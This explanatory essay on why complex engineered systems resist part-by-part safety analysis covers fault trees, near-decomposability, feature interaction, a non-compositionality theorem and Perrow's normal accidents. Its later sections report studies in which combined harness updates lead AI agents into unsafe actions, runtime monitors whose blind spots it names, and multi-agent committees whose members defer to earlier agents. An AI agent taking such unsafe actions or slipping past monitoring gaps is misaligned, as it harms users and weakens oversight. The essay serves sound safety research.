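# Why some engineered systems cannot be analysed part by part, and how their safety is assured

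## What it means to analyse a system part by part

Safety engineering tries to keep machines, plants and services from doing harm. Its usual method is to divide a system into parts, find out how each part can go wrong, and combine the findings into a judgement about the whole. An aircraft maker, for example, estimates how often a pump or a sensor breaks, works out what follows from each breakage, and uses the results to estimate the risk for the whole aircraft. The nuclear industry, the chemical industry and space agencies use similar analyses. Some safety researchers argue that the method fails for systems with many interacting parts, especially when those parts include software, human operators and whole organisations. This argument needs to be judged with some care because it combines claims of very different strength.

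### Hazards, losses and risk

A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in a system will not accept, such as a death, an injury or a wrecked machine. A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2011) lists as hazards toxic chemicals escaping from a refinery, two aircraft flying closer together than the rules allow, and the doors of a commuter train opening between stations. Open doors hurt nobody in an empty carriage, but they can lead to a loss if a passenger is leaning on them. A designer has much more control over the doors than over where passengers lean.

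Leveson, an MIT engineer and a leading critic of the traditional method, also counts lost missions, money and information as losses. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021), a report by a University of York team for the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation, considers only harm to people. It defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, risk as the combination of the likelihood of harm and its severity, and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk.

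Engineers usually grade severity in words, from a single minor injury up to multiple deaths, and try to put numbers on likelihood. For civil aircraft, the target is at most one catastrophic event in a billion flying hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for more than 100,000 years to log that many hours, so test flights cannot show that a new design meets the target. Engineers have to calculate the figure instead, starting from parts they can test in a reasonable time, and this is much of the appeal of analysing a system part by part.

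Robustness is a system's ability to cope with foreseen events, such as an engine failure that the designers planned for, while resilience is its ability to absorb unforeseen events and stay safe, if necessary with reduced function. Complexity scientists use "resilience" to mean a return to the original state, but McDermid and colleagues chose the wider sense to include systems that fall back to a reduced but safe service, as UK air traffic management did in December 2014. In their view, analyses that trace causes can at most make a system more robust, because an analyst can only trace causes that someone has foreseen.

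### Dividing a system, and what the division assumes

Before dividing a system, the analyst has to decide where it ends and how finely to divide it. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, illustrates both choices with a telephone. If the complaint is that the bell is too quiet, the system is little more than the telephone on the desk, but if the complaint is static on the line, the system also includes the cable, the junction box on the pole and perhaps much more. The analyst also chooses a limit of resolution, the smallest parts the analysis will consider. For the telephone, these might be the screws and the transmitter, but not their molecules. An analyst who wants a failure probability should stop at components for which failure data exist. Choosing a limit excludes any interactions below that level from the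 analysis.

Analytic decomposition divides a physical system into separate components and its behaviour into separate events in time. Engineers study each one alone and then combine the results. Leveson gives three conditions for this to work. Separating the parts must not distort what is being studied. Each component must behave the same on the test bench as in the plant, which rules out feedback loops, where a component's actions affect it in turn through other components. The rules for combining the results must also be simple enough that an analyst can examine the interactions pairwise.

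Many steel bridges meet these conditions well. An engineer can measure the strength of a steel bar in a laboratory, calculate the load that each bar carries in the bridge, and compare the two. Leveson grants that the assumptions are reasonable for much of the physical world and that structural mechanics depends on them. A gas does not meet them because it has too many colliding molecules to follow individually, but the molecules are so alike and their motion so random that averages describe it well. Leveson is concerned with systems between the bridge and the gas, which are too intricate to analyse completely and too structured for averages to describe well. Systems theorists call this organised complexity, and Leveson attributes it to many engineered systems built since the Second World War, particularly complex software.

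### The techniques

Most of the techniques share a model of how faults lead to failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines its terms. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years. For example, a wrong line of code has no effect until the program runs it. Once active, a fault produces an error, which may spread inside the component. If the error affects the service the component provides to others, the component fails. That failure is a fault in the larger system, where the same sequence can repeat.

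On this definition, a service also fails when it meets an inadequate specification. Component failure in the narrower sense means that a part no longer does what it was specified to do, which excludes such cases. Much of the criticism of part-by-part analysis concerns these cases.

Fault tree analysis follows the chain backwards. The analyst starts from an undesired event at the level of the whole system, the top event, asks which combinations of lower events could bring it about, and joins them by logical gates, going down as far as the limit of resolution. Take a plant with two cooling pumps, either of which can do the job alone. The top event is "no cooling". It requires pump A and pump B both to fail, so an AND gate joins the two. If each pump fails to start on one occasion in a thousand, and the failures are independent, then

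P(no cooling) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. If the plant needed both pumps running, an OR gate would join them, and the probability of losing cooling would be 0.001 + 0.001 − 0.000001 = 0.001999, about two thousand times as high.

Testing the whole cooling system to confirm a failure probability of one in a million would take millions of starts, whereas confirming one in a thousand for a single pump takes thousands. Multiplying the two pumps' probabilities gives the figure for the system, but only if their failures are independent. If A and B are the failures of the two pumps, the general rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A). The last factor stays at 0.001 only if the failure of one pump makes the failure of the other no more likely. A common-cause failure, such as a flood that submerges both motors, can make that factor many times larger.

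Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the parts to the whole. Engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects of each failure on the system. A pump may fail to start, stop while running, or leak, and each failure affects the plant differently. FMEA is thorough about single components but weak on combinations of failures, which fault trees are designed to analyse. It can also be done without probabilities. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency turned away from numerical risk analysis because an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success, and it relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

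A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what the designers intended the system to do. A team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each intended flow or action in the design, and asks what could cause each deviation and what its consequences would be. Reverse flow in the cooling pipe, for instance, might require only a pressure difference that the designers had not expected. Because the team considers deviations as well as breakages, a HAZOP can find problems that occur even when every component works. It needs a clear statement of the intention, but McDermid and colleagues point out that engineers often cannot specify the desired behaviour of complex systems.

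Leveson's lecture slides, *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, describe the traditional approach as rating the reliability of each component separately and then combining the ratings into a value for the system. This is a fair account of the pump arithmetic but less fair to the people who wrote the manuals. Vesely and colleagues state that interaction generally keeps a system from being equal to the sum of its parts. They give the example of a four-engine aircraft. When one engine fails, it becomes in effect a different aircraft, which lands differently. When two fail, it becomes one of six different aircraft, depending on which two. An analyst can build such interactions into a fault tree, because its gates join the parts. It is therefore more accurate to criticise the method for leaving out interactions that nobody has thought of than for ignoring interaction altogether.

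### Complicated systems, complex systems and near-decomposability

Size alone does not prevent engineers from analysing a system part by part. A complicated system may have many parts and interactions, but an engineer can still predict everything it will do. In a complex system, important behaviour arises from interactions between the parts and cannot be predicted by studying each part separately. A property that belongs to the whole system and to no single part is called an emergent property, and safety is one example. Leveson observes that an engineer can measure a valve's reliability on its own, but cannot judge whether the valve is safe without knowing which plant it is in.

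McDermid and colleagues class an aircraft as complicated, but they treat the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as an emergent failure of a system that included the pilots. These classifications are consistent because the system boundary differs between them. Whether a system is complex therefore depends partly on where the analyst draws its boundary, and an analyst can make a complex system look merely complicated by leaving the people out.

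*The Architecture of Complexity* (Herbert Simon, 1962) stated exactly when analysis by parts succeeds. Simon illustrated the condition with an imaginary building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good insulating walls divide the building into rooms, and poorly insulating partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the temperature is nearly even within each room but may still differ a good deal between rooms. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

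Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. In a square table of these rates that keeps each room's cubicles together, the large numbers sit in blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and every number outside the blocks is below some small bound ε. Simon called a system of this form nearly decomposable. Each of its subsystems behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, and over a long time depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is then enough.

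The fault tree for the two pumps relies on the same property. A pump's bearings, seals and windings act on one another strongly and constantly, but the tree represents them all with the single number 0.001. This is sound as long as the rest of the plant depends on the pump only through something as coarse as whether it is running. It is no longer sound if, for example, vibration from a worn bearing travels down the pipe and disturbs a sensor.

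Simon admitted that very few conceivable systems have this structure, but he thought that they are common in nature, and he used a story about two watchmakers to explain why. A watchmaker who builds a thousand-part watch out of stable subassemblies of about ten elements loses little work when he is interrupted. A rival whose unfinished watches fall apart at every interruption can take thousands of times as long. By the same reasoning, complex things mostly don't get finished unless they form from stable subassemblies. Designers have a similar reason to work in modules.

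The condition is harder to rely on in modern engineered systems. Simon remarked that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interactions over great distances, so closeness in space no longer shows which parts affect each other. A data network has the same effect inside a car or a power grid. The heat equations are also linear, so a small leak through a wall has a small effect. In a system with thresholds, however, a link that is weak on average can carry the one signal that triggers a shutdown, so a small ε gives little assurance that the parts can be analysed separately.

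The essay *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects more broadly that Simon's picture of hierarchy is significantly incomplete compared with the theory of complex adaptive systems, which deals with many actors who adjust to one another. It notes that Simon had still not adopted that theory's assumptions in 1996. The objection concerns his account of social processes, so it applies more strongly to a hospital or an airline than to a pump room.

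### What "cannot be decomposed" can mean

The claim that a complex system cannot be decomposed for analysis has at least three meanings.

Saying that a system cannot be analysed part by part can mean that the analysis is impossible in principle. Even someone who knew every part and every interaction, and had unlimited computing power, could not derive how the whole system will behave.

A weaker claim is that the system's behaviour follows from its parts and their interactions, but the derivation is too long or intricate for anyone to carry out in practice. This was Simon's own position. He held that the whole is more than the sum of its parts only in the pragmatic sense that inferring its properties is "not a trivial matter", and that one person can be a reductionist in principle and a holist in practice. He added that important systems without a hierarchy of subsystems, if any exist, might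 largely escape our understanding, because working out their behaviour would exceed human memory and powers of computation.

Engineers may also lack a full description of a component, of the links between components, or of the surroundings in which the system will run. A trained neural network is one such component, since its builders can print out every number in it and still be unable to explain its decisions. Another is a sealed unit whose supplier will not disclose the design, though a contract that requires disclosure would solve that problem. Faster computers do not help an engineer who lacks the description. They can help when the description is complete but the calculation is too long, a case in which further disclosure would not help. Neither would help if the analysis were impossible in principle.

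The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, shows how these meanings differ. It runs on a grid of square cells, each of them alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. These rules are complete, so no knowledge is missing, yet they produce patterns that few people would guess from reading them. The best known is the glider, a group of five live cells that reappears every four steps one cell further along the diagonal, so the pattern moves across the grid although the cells stay in place.

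The glider is predictable in principle, since anyone with squared paper can derive it from the rules in four steps. In practice, people generally cannot tell where a large pattern will end up just by looking at it. They have to run it, which may take a long time.

The Game of Life also has a limit in principle. A working computer can be built out of Life patterns, so no general procedure can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever die out. The same holds for ordinary computer programs. But this result supports the critics less than they might hope, because it concerns an unlimited future. We can still derive the next thousand steps, and safety questions usually cover a fixed period, such as one flight or the working life of a plant.

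McDermid and colleagues call a system complex if some of its behaviours are emergent and "unpredictable from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone". Read literally, this means that such behaviours cannot be predicted from that knowledge even in principle. However, their example of a small complex system is the Game of Life, whose behaviour can be worked out from the parts, the interactions and the starting pattern. The definition might still hold if "alone" excludes knowledge of the starting state and the environment, which a prediction also requires, and the environment of an open system such as road traffic is hard to specify. But the definition would then be much weaker than it looks, because nobody can predict even a pendulum's swing without knowing its starting position.

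Their practical advice fits the weaker meanings better. They expect engineers to learn how a complex system reacts by observing it and, to an extent, by simulating it, and they suggest that a simulation with pilots responding to failures could have revealed the 737 MAX problem. Such a simulation combines the parts and lets them interact. If it can reveal the failure, then the failure follows from the parts and their interactions, and the obstacle to predicting it was the labour of working it out, or ignorance of how pilots would respond.

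## How safe parts combine into an unsafe whole

When customers began to take several optional telephone services at once, engineers ran into failures that testing each service alone could not reveal. They called the problem feature interaction. For example, call forwarding sends a call to another number when the line is busy, while call waiting tells the customer that a second caller is on the line. Each works as designed without the other, but if a line has both, a second call during a conversation triggers both features, and their responses conflict.

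In *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?*, Bredereke describes a conflict between two telephone products that both use the # key. Callers with a Bell calling card press # to start another call without authorising the card again. Meridian voice mail uses # to mark the end of a mailbox number or a password. A customer who phones the voice mail system with the calling card needs the key for both purposes. Both products meet their specifications, so neither component has failed. Telephone switches came to have hundreds of proprietary features, and Bredereke notes that nobody could check the combinations any more.

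Better specifications of the parts may not help. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) discusses two plugins for the blogging software WordPress. One looks for the marker "[:weather:]" and the other turns the characters ":]" into a smiley. The weather marker ends in those characters, so the smiley plugin breaks the marker if it runs first. Once developers know about this clash, they can fix it by setting the order in which the plugins run. To rule out all such clashes in advance, they could specify that each plugin receives the original text, but then no two plugins could work on the same post. If they instead require each plugin to allow for any change that another might have made, they can guarantee nothing about the result.

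Parts can also interact even when the design doesn't connect them. In a home with an automatic heater, ceiling fan and window opener, the fan may blow the heater's warm air out of the window. An engineer would need to model the house's layout and airflow to specify how each device affects the room's temperature.

Even repairing a part can make the whole system worse. Kästner and colleagues describe an experiment on a program that captions photographs using three trained models: one lists the objects in the picture, another writes candidate sentences, and a third picks the best. For one photograph, the program mentioned a teddy bear on top of a computer, though there was no computer in the picture. When the experimenters replaced the list of objects with a correct one, the program produced a less accurate caption, which described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear.

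Pamela Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* points out that some interactions are useful and that the boundary between good and bad is often subjective. Someone therefore has to find the interactions and then judge which of them do harm. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2003) sorts the research on telephone services into software engineering approaches, formal methods, and techniques that deal with interactions while the system is running.

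### The non-compositionality theorem

A property is compositional if a whole has it whenever all its parts do. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that safety is not compositional in a simple model of systems built from capabilities. A capability is anything a system can do, such as searching a database or booking a flight. Each rule in the model has a set of preconditions S and a set of results T, and it adds every capability in T only once the system has every capability in S.

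The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything the system can eventually do if it starts with A. Computing it means starting with A, applying every rule whose preconditions are all present, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

The counterexample needs three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which only f is forbidden, and one rule:

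{u₁, u₂} → {f}

For instance, u₁ might be reading confidential customer records, u₂ sending email to outsiders, and f leaking the records. An agent that has only u₁ cannot fire the rule, so cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe. By the same reasoning cl({u₂}) = {u₂} is safe. Put the two together and the rule fires:

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

The combined set is unsafe although both parts passed the check.

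Without joint preconditions, two safe parts would always make a safe whole. If every rule had a single precondition, we could trace any capability of the combined system back along a chain of rules to one starting capability. That starting capability came from one of the two parts, so that part could have reached the same result alone.

Joint preconditions are common in practice. Spera examined 900 recorded or constructed sequences of tool use from two public datasets and found at least one joint precondition in 42.6% of them. The figure depends partly on an automatic labelling rule, and it counts joint preconditions of every kind, which are usually harmless. For example, booking a trip may require both a price and a visa check.

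Spera grants that the mathematics is old. Logicians knew it from Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if a and b, then c", and computer scientists knew it from Petri nets, a notation for processes in which a step can require several conditions to hold. Security specialists have long studied attackers who combine harmless-looking permissions. Safety engineers use the same mathematics in fault trees, where the rule in the counterexample is an AND gate, like the one that joins the two cooling pumps.

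So the theorem is a reason not to approve a system merely because each part has passed a separate check. Even a non-compositional system can be easy to analyse from a description of its parts and the rules that join them. Spera's algorithm keeps a counter of missing preconditions for each rule, lowers the counter whenever one of them appears, and fires the rule when the counter reaches zero. With n capabilities and m rules of at most k preconditions each, the work grows in proportion to n + mk. For 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 rules with five preconditions each, that is on the order of 51,000 elementary steps, which a laptop completes in well under a second.

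The closure algorithm can quickly check whether a set is a minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed. For a set of 50 capabilities, this takes 51 short calculations, one for the full set and one with each member left out. Spera states that recognising a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, but that would mean that no fast method is known. Listing every minimal unsafe set can take much longer because there can be so many. If a forbidden result needs twenty ingredients and the system can obtain each in two ways, there are more than a million such sets.

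A more serious limitation is that all these calculations need a complete list of rules. In the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, a catalyst reacted with a liquid that Shell had believed was safe to use with it. A closure computed from Shell's beliefs would not have included the explosion. The model also assumes that a system never loses a capability and that the order of events does not matter, so it cannot represent the two WordPress plugins. The theorem does not rule out assume-guarantee contracts, in which each part is guaranteed to behave in a certain way as long as its neighbours meet stated conditions, because such contracts contain information about the combination.

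### An experiment on combined updates

A proof that safe parts can combine badly does not show whether they do so in real systems. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for such cases in AI agents. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model its memory, instructions, reusable procedures and tools. Some harnesses now revise themselves based on experience, so changes to different components accumulate.

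In one example of this danger, a standing rule gives a group of authorised users access to bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds an account to the agent's memory. Neither update alone gives Bob access to the account, but together they do.

For each test, Zhang and colleagues took one task and two updates to different components, and ran the agent with neither update, with each update alone, and with both. Everything else stayed the same, including the model, Qwen3-32B. A pair was eligible only if the original agent was safe and each update alone left it safe and still able to do the task. The researchers counted a failure when the agent violated safety only with both updates. They also inspected the tool calls and their effects, where available, for evidence that the violation arose only from the combination. The updates were generated by published methods for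 improving agents and were not designed as attacks.

The table gives the results in three test environments, together with the results of two safeguards.

| Test environment | Eligible pairs | Unsafe together | Unsafe with the authors' monitor | Unsafe with every action checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 2 | 1 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 0 | 0 |
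| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 1 | 0 |

The study then tested updates in threes, running all eight configurations for each triple. A triple was eligible only if the agent stayed safe and useful with no update, with each update alone and with each pair. With all three updates, the agent was unsafe for 15 of 138 eligible triples in AgentDojo and 3 of 578 in Agent Security Bench, and a developer who had tested only up to pairs would have missed all 18.

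These results show that the failures occur, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often they occur. All 157 AgentDojo pairs come from 60 variants of one banking task and a pool of eleven updates, so the 22 failures may share a few causes. Agent-SafetyBench had only eleven eligible pairs, which are too few to estimate a rate. In Agent Security Bench, the tool updates gave agents powers with serious consequences, such as shutting down a system, and ordinary updates might not give agents such powers. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not estimate the failure rate of deployed agents.

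Checks on single components ruled out 443 of AgentDojo's 600 initial pairs before their combinations were considered. In those pairs, the original agent was unsafe, or an update was unsafe or unhelpful by itself.

Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. If a harness has d kinds of component and n versions of each, and a combination uses at most one version of each kind, the number of combinations of two or more is

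C(d,2)n² + C(d,3)n³ + … + C(d,d)nᵈ

where C(d,k) is the number of ways to choose k kinds out of d. With three kinds, this comes to 3n² pairs and n³ triples. Ten versions of each give 300 + 1,000 = 1,300 combinations, and a hundred versions give 30,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,030,000. At half a minute per test, the smaller number takes about eleven hours and the larger nearly a year, for a single task. Adding one more version to a harness with a hundred of each creates another 10,200 combinations. More kinds of component make matters worse still: six kinds with only ten versions each produce 1,771,500.

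The monitor avoids most of this work by checking combinations only when they occur. It keeps a list of groups of component versions that might affect one another. When a component is updated, the monitor generates new groups from known interactions near that component, and a smaller language model filters out the implausible ones. While the agent works, the monitor tracks which versions are involved in the current decision. Once every member of a listed group is active, the monitor checks the agent's next action and blocks it if it is unsafe.

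This left three failures out of 43, compared with one when a checker examined every action. The monitor called the checker for 20% to 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. The agent remained about as useful, or slightly more so. Two existing methods that test updates before adopting them left 12 and 14 failures. Such tests can expose only interactions that occur during the test runs.

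The comparison favours the monitor in one respect, because its checker applied the same safety criterion that the benchmark used to score violations. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the monitor runs checks at the right moments. Outside a benchmark, a checker must also recognise an unsafe action without being given the criterion, and a group missing from the list would never trigger a check.

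### The same parts in a different order

A system's behaviour can change even if no part is added or altered. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, gave four copies of a language model different roles in judging loan applications: regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. The agents worked in sequence, each reading the application and the earlier agents' opinions, and the last one made the decision. The researchers generated 5,760 artificial applications from every combination of a fixed list of names, ages, visa statuses, incomes, credit scores and loan sizes, and varied the order of the agents.

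With Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), the share of applications approved ranged from 36.4% to 95.4% across the 24 possible orders, a spread of 59 percentage points. The spread was 21.7 points with Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and about 21 with Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters), which was tested in only eight orders. The paper's main text gives narrower ranges for the two Llama models than its appendix does, so their exact spreads are uncertain.

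Still, all 24 arrangements contain the same four agents, so testing each agent in isolation could not distinguish an arrangement that approves a third of applicants from one that approves nearly all. Part of the spread may arise simply because changing the order also changes which role makes the final decision. Bajaj and colleagues reply that the roles' approval rates are much closer together when each role acts alone.

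They then had the four agents assess each application independently and a fifth make the decision based on their opinions. This removes the effect of order. But the small model approved 98.3% of applications, including about 95% of those with low credit scores, so its decisions revealed almost nothing about risk. The large Llama model approved 81.7%, with approvals rising from 75% for low credit scores to 90% for high ones.

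The paper's claim that safety depends on the arrangement and "not on model scale" goes further than these results. Scale determined whether the committee with a judge was of any use, and the larger models were far less sensitive to order. Bajaj and colleagues report that larger models agree with one another more than 99.9% of the time and almost never correct an earlier agent's error, which they interpret as deference. But copies of one capable model might agree often even if they never saw each other's answers. The study also measured approvals rather than harm, and it used models from 2024. It supports a modest recommendation to test the arrangement that will be used and to test it again if the order changes. Four agents can be ordered in 24 ways, so this takes at most 24 runs of the test set.

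### Testing combinations without testing them all

Software testers have evidence that the argument from sheer numbers is too pessimistic, because it rests on the assumption that any combination might be the dangerous one. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied software failures between 1999 and 2004 and counted how many factors had to take particular values before each failure appeared. A failure that requires "altitude = 0 and volume < 2.2", for example, involves two factors. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, most failures involved one or two factors, progressively fewer involved three to six, and none involved more.

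Combinatorial interaction testing relies on this pattern. Consider a machine with 20 controls, each with ten settings. It has 10²⁰ possible configurations, far too many to test. The number of ways to set any two of the controls is much smaller:

C(20,2) × 10² = 190 × 100 = 19,000

Every test sets all 20 controls at once, so it covers 190 of these pairs. Covering all the pairs takes at least 100 tests, and fewer than 200 are enough if they are well chosen. Testers call such a set of tests a covering array. According to NIST, if there are n factors with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any t factors grows roughly as vᵗ log n. Testers can therefore handle hundreds of factors, but not many values per factor, and NIST advises keeping to fewer than about ten values.

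The saving is smaller for the agent harness with three kinds of component. Each test runs one version of every kind together. With ten versions of each, 100 tests can cover all 300 pairs but only 100 of the 1,000 triples, so they could easily miss three-way failures like the 18 that Zhang and colleagues found. Covering every triple takes 1,000 tests.

In *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, Kuhn calls the evidence for this pattern "certainly not conclusive". He lists six sets of data, on medical devices, a browser, a web server, a NASA database, network security and an aircraft collision-avoidance module, in which the largest number of factors involved in a failure was between four and six. Most of the evidence comes from failures that occurred naturally, which are biased towards those that need few factors. If a failure requires six factors to each take one particular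 value out of ten, it appears in about one random case in a million, so it may never get into a bug report. Missing such a failure is harder to accept for an aircraft maker with a target of one catastrophe in a billion flying hours than for a web developer.

Testing every configuration removes the bias. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017) did this in *Test them all, is it worth it?* for JHipster, a program that generates web applications from a menu of options. Building the test system took eight person-months, and running all 26,256 configurations took 4,376 hours of computer time. More than a third of the configurations failed. Six faults caused nearly all the failures; five involved two options each, and one involved four.

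Each of the six faults came from a combination of options. Testing eight configurations that together included every option found only two of the faults, and the 12 configurations that the JHipster team routinely tested found none. Testing 41 configurations that covered every pair of options found five, and testing 126 that covered every triple found all six, though finding the four-option fault took some luck. Testing 41 randomly chosen configurations found 4.5 on average. The critics of part-by-part checking are right about where these faults lie, but a small fraction of the possible tests was enough to find them.

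Results were much less encouraging for train-control software. In *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing*, Ahmed, Enoiu and colleagues (2020) created 1,368 faulty versions of 37 programs from the train maker Bombardier. Each version had one small change, such as an AND block replaced by an XOR block. Tests covering all pairs of input values detected 52% of the faults on average, compared with 57% for all triples and 60% for all combinations of four, but these differences were not statistically significant.

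Ahmed and colleagues suggest that faults may involve more factors than earlier studies found. They also raise another explanation that fits their results at least as well. These programs respond to when an input changes and to its exact value, but the tests varied only combinations of chosen values. If too few factors were the main problem, testing combinations of four factors instead of two should have helped more. The tests also left an average of 12% to 16% of the programs' branches unexecuted, which NIST treats as a sign that the testers chose the wrong input values. Some of the altered programs may behave exactly like the originals, in which case no test could have detected them and the true detection rate is higher.

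Machines that interact with the physical world commonly involve timing and continuous values, so the weakness matters for safety, and it affects machine learning tests too. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies the method to inputs such as a drone's ground speed and radar readings, but the tester must first divide each continuous quantity into a finite set of values. Tests that cover every combination can still miss a failure that depends on a narrow range within one of those divisions. *TestifAI* (2026) adds that earlier combinatorial methods for deep learning aim for diverse inputs and wide coverage and do not predict how an interaction will change a model's behaviour. If fog and a tilted camera each barely reduce an image classifier's accuracy, a covering array can ensure that the two are tested together, but it does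 not estimate in advance how accurate the classifier will be under both.

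## Tight coupling and shared causes of failure

A dangerous combination of parts does less harm when someone has time to notice it and step in. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents around this point after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some kinds of system will have serious accidents however carefully people design and run them.

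### Normal Accident Theory

Perrow classified systems by their interactive complexity and by how tightly their parts are coupled. Interactive complexity is the potential for interactions that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Systems without it are linear. On an assembly line, for example, when one station stops, everyone knows which others will run out of work. In a tightly coupled system, disturbances spread quickly from part to part, leaving little time or slack to intervene. Operators of an overheating chemical reactor, for instance, may have only minutes to act. A university is loosely coupled, since it can reschedule a lecture if the lecturer falls ill.

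Perrow put the two properties on a chart with four fields, which contained examples such as these:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms, mines |

He expected what he called system accidents in systems that combine tight coupling with complex interactions. In these accidents, several small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw, and the effects spread before the operators understand what is happening. He also saw a dilemma for management. Operators need freedom to investigate odd signs and improvise because the interactions are complex, but they also need drilled responses under central control because the coupling is tight. He thought no organisation could provide both.

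Three Mile Island was Perrow's model case. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. A control-room light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut while coolant escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps came on automatically, but the operators throttled them because a gauge suggested that the system held too much water and they had been trained not to overfill it. About half the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) cite it in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* as an accident that happened because operators followed their instructions.

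The relief valve was a safety device, and Perrow collected many cases in which such devices caused trouble. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for extra safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Every added safety device brings new parts that can interact with the old ones and encourages people to take more risk. Perrow concluded that societies should not build tightly coupled, complex systems whose accidents would be catastrophic.

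Accidents can be inevitable across an industry even when they are rare at each plant. Suppose that each of 400 plants has one chance in a thousand of a serious accident in any year. The chance of at least one accident somewhere within ten years is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. The same arithmetic makes the collapse of a bridge nearly certain, given enough bridges. A regulator needs to know the accident rate, which cannot be calculated from Perrow's two properties.

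### High reliability organisations

A group of researchers including Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Karl Weick studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents: two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, the managers of an electricity grid, and firefighting teams. They credited the good record to agreement that safety and performance were both top priorities, to learning from simulations and stories as well as from accidents, and to plenty of spare equipment and double-checking by people. They also thought these organisations had avoided Perrow's dilemma; for example, a carrier has a strict chain of command, yet the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

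Dulac and colleagues reply that air traffic control and aircraft carriers never had the combination Perrow considered dangerous, interactive complexity with tight coupling. Air traffic control is safe because its designers decoupled it. They divided the sky into sectors with strictly limited handovers, and they keep aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The researchers visited carriers in peacetime, when a carrier can delay or divert its aircraft. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that the staff had nearly full technical knowledge of what they were doing, which rules out interactive complexity. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, had just over 4,000 critical components and flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems with them. The argument is persuasive for carriers and air traffic control, but it does not cover the electricity grid, where a disturbance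 can cross a country in seconds.

Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, meaning spare parts that take over when others fail. Designers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove links between parts, fit interlocks that block dangerous actions, or add protection that works whatever the cause of the accident, such as lifeboats. Several of these measures simplify the system, so the argument that every safety measure adds complexity does not apply to them. This answers Perrow's pessimism well, but it accepts his diagnosis that complexity and tight coupling cause accidents, since much of the advice is to reduce them. Dulac and colleagues also object that he assumes accidents begin with component failures.

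Both theories are hard to test. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac and colleagues point out that one can imagine a failure in every second of dangerous work, so almost any organisation still operating would qualify. They suggest comparing accident rates for the same activity instead, and on that measure aircraft carrier landings do rather badly.

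They do not make the same complaint about Perrow, but it applies to him too. He placed systems on his chart by his own judgement and set no date by which an accident had to happen, so a long record without accidents cannot refute his theory. If someone points to a safe system, a defender can always reclassify it as loosely coupled. The facts about air traffic sectors are a sound reason to reclassify them, but the critics cited those facts after the safety record was known. A fair test would have raters score complexity and coupling without knowing the accident history, and then compare accident rates among systems whose parts fail about equally often.

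### What a second pump is worth

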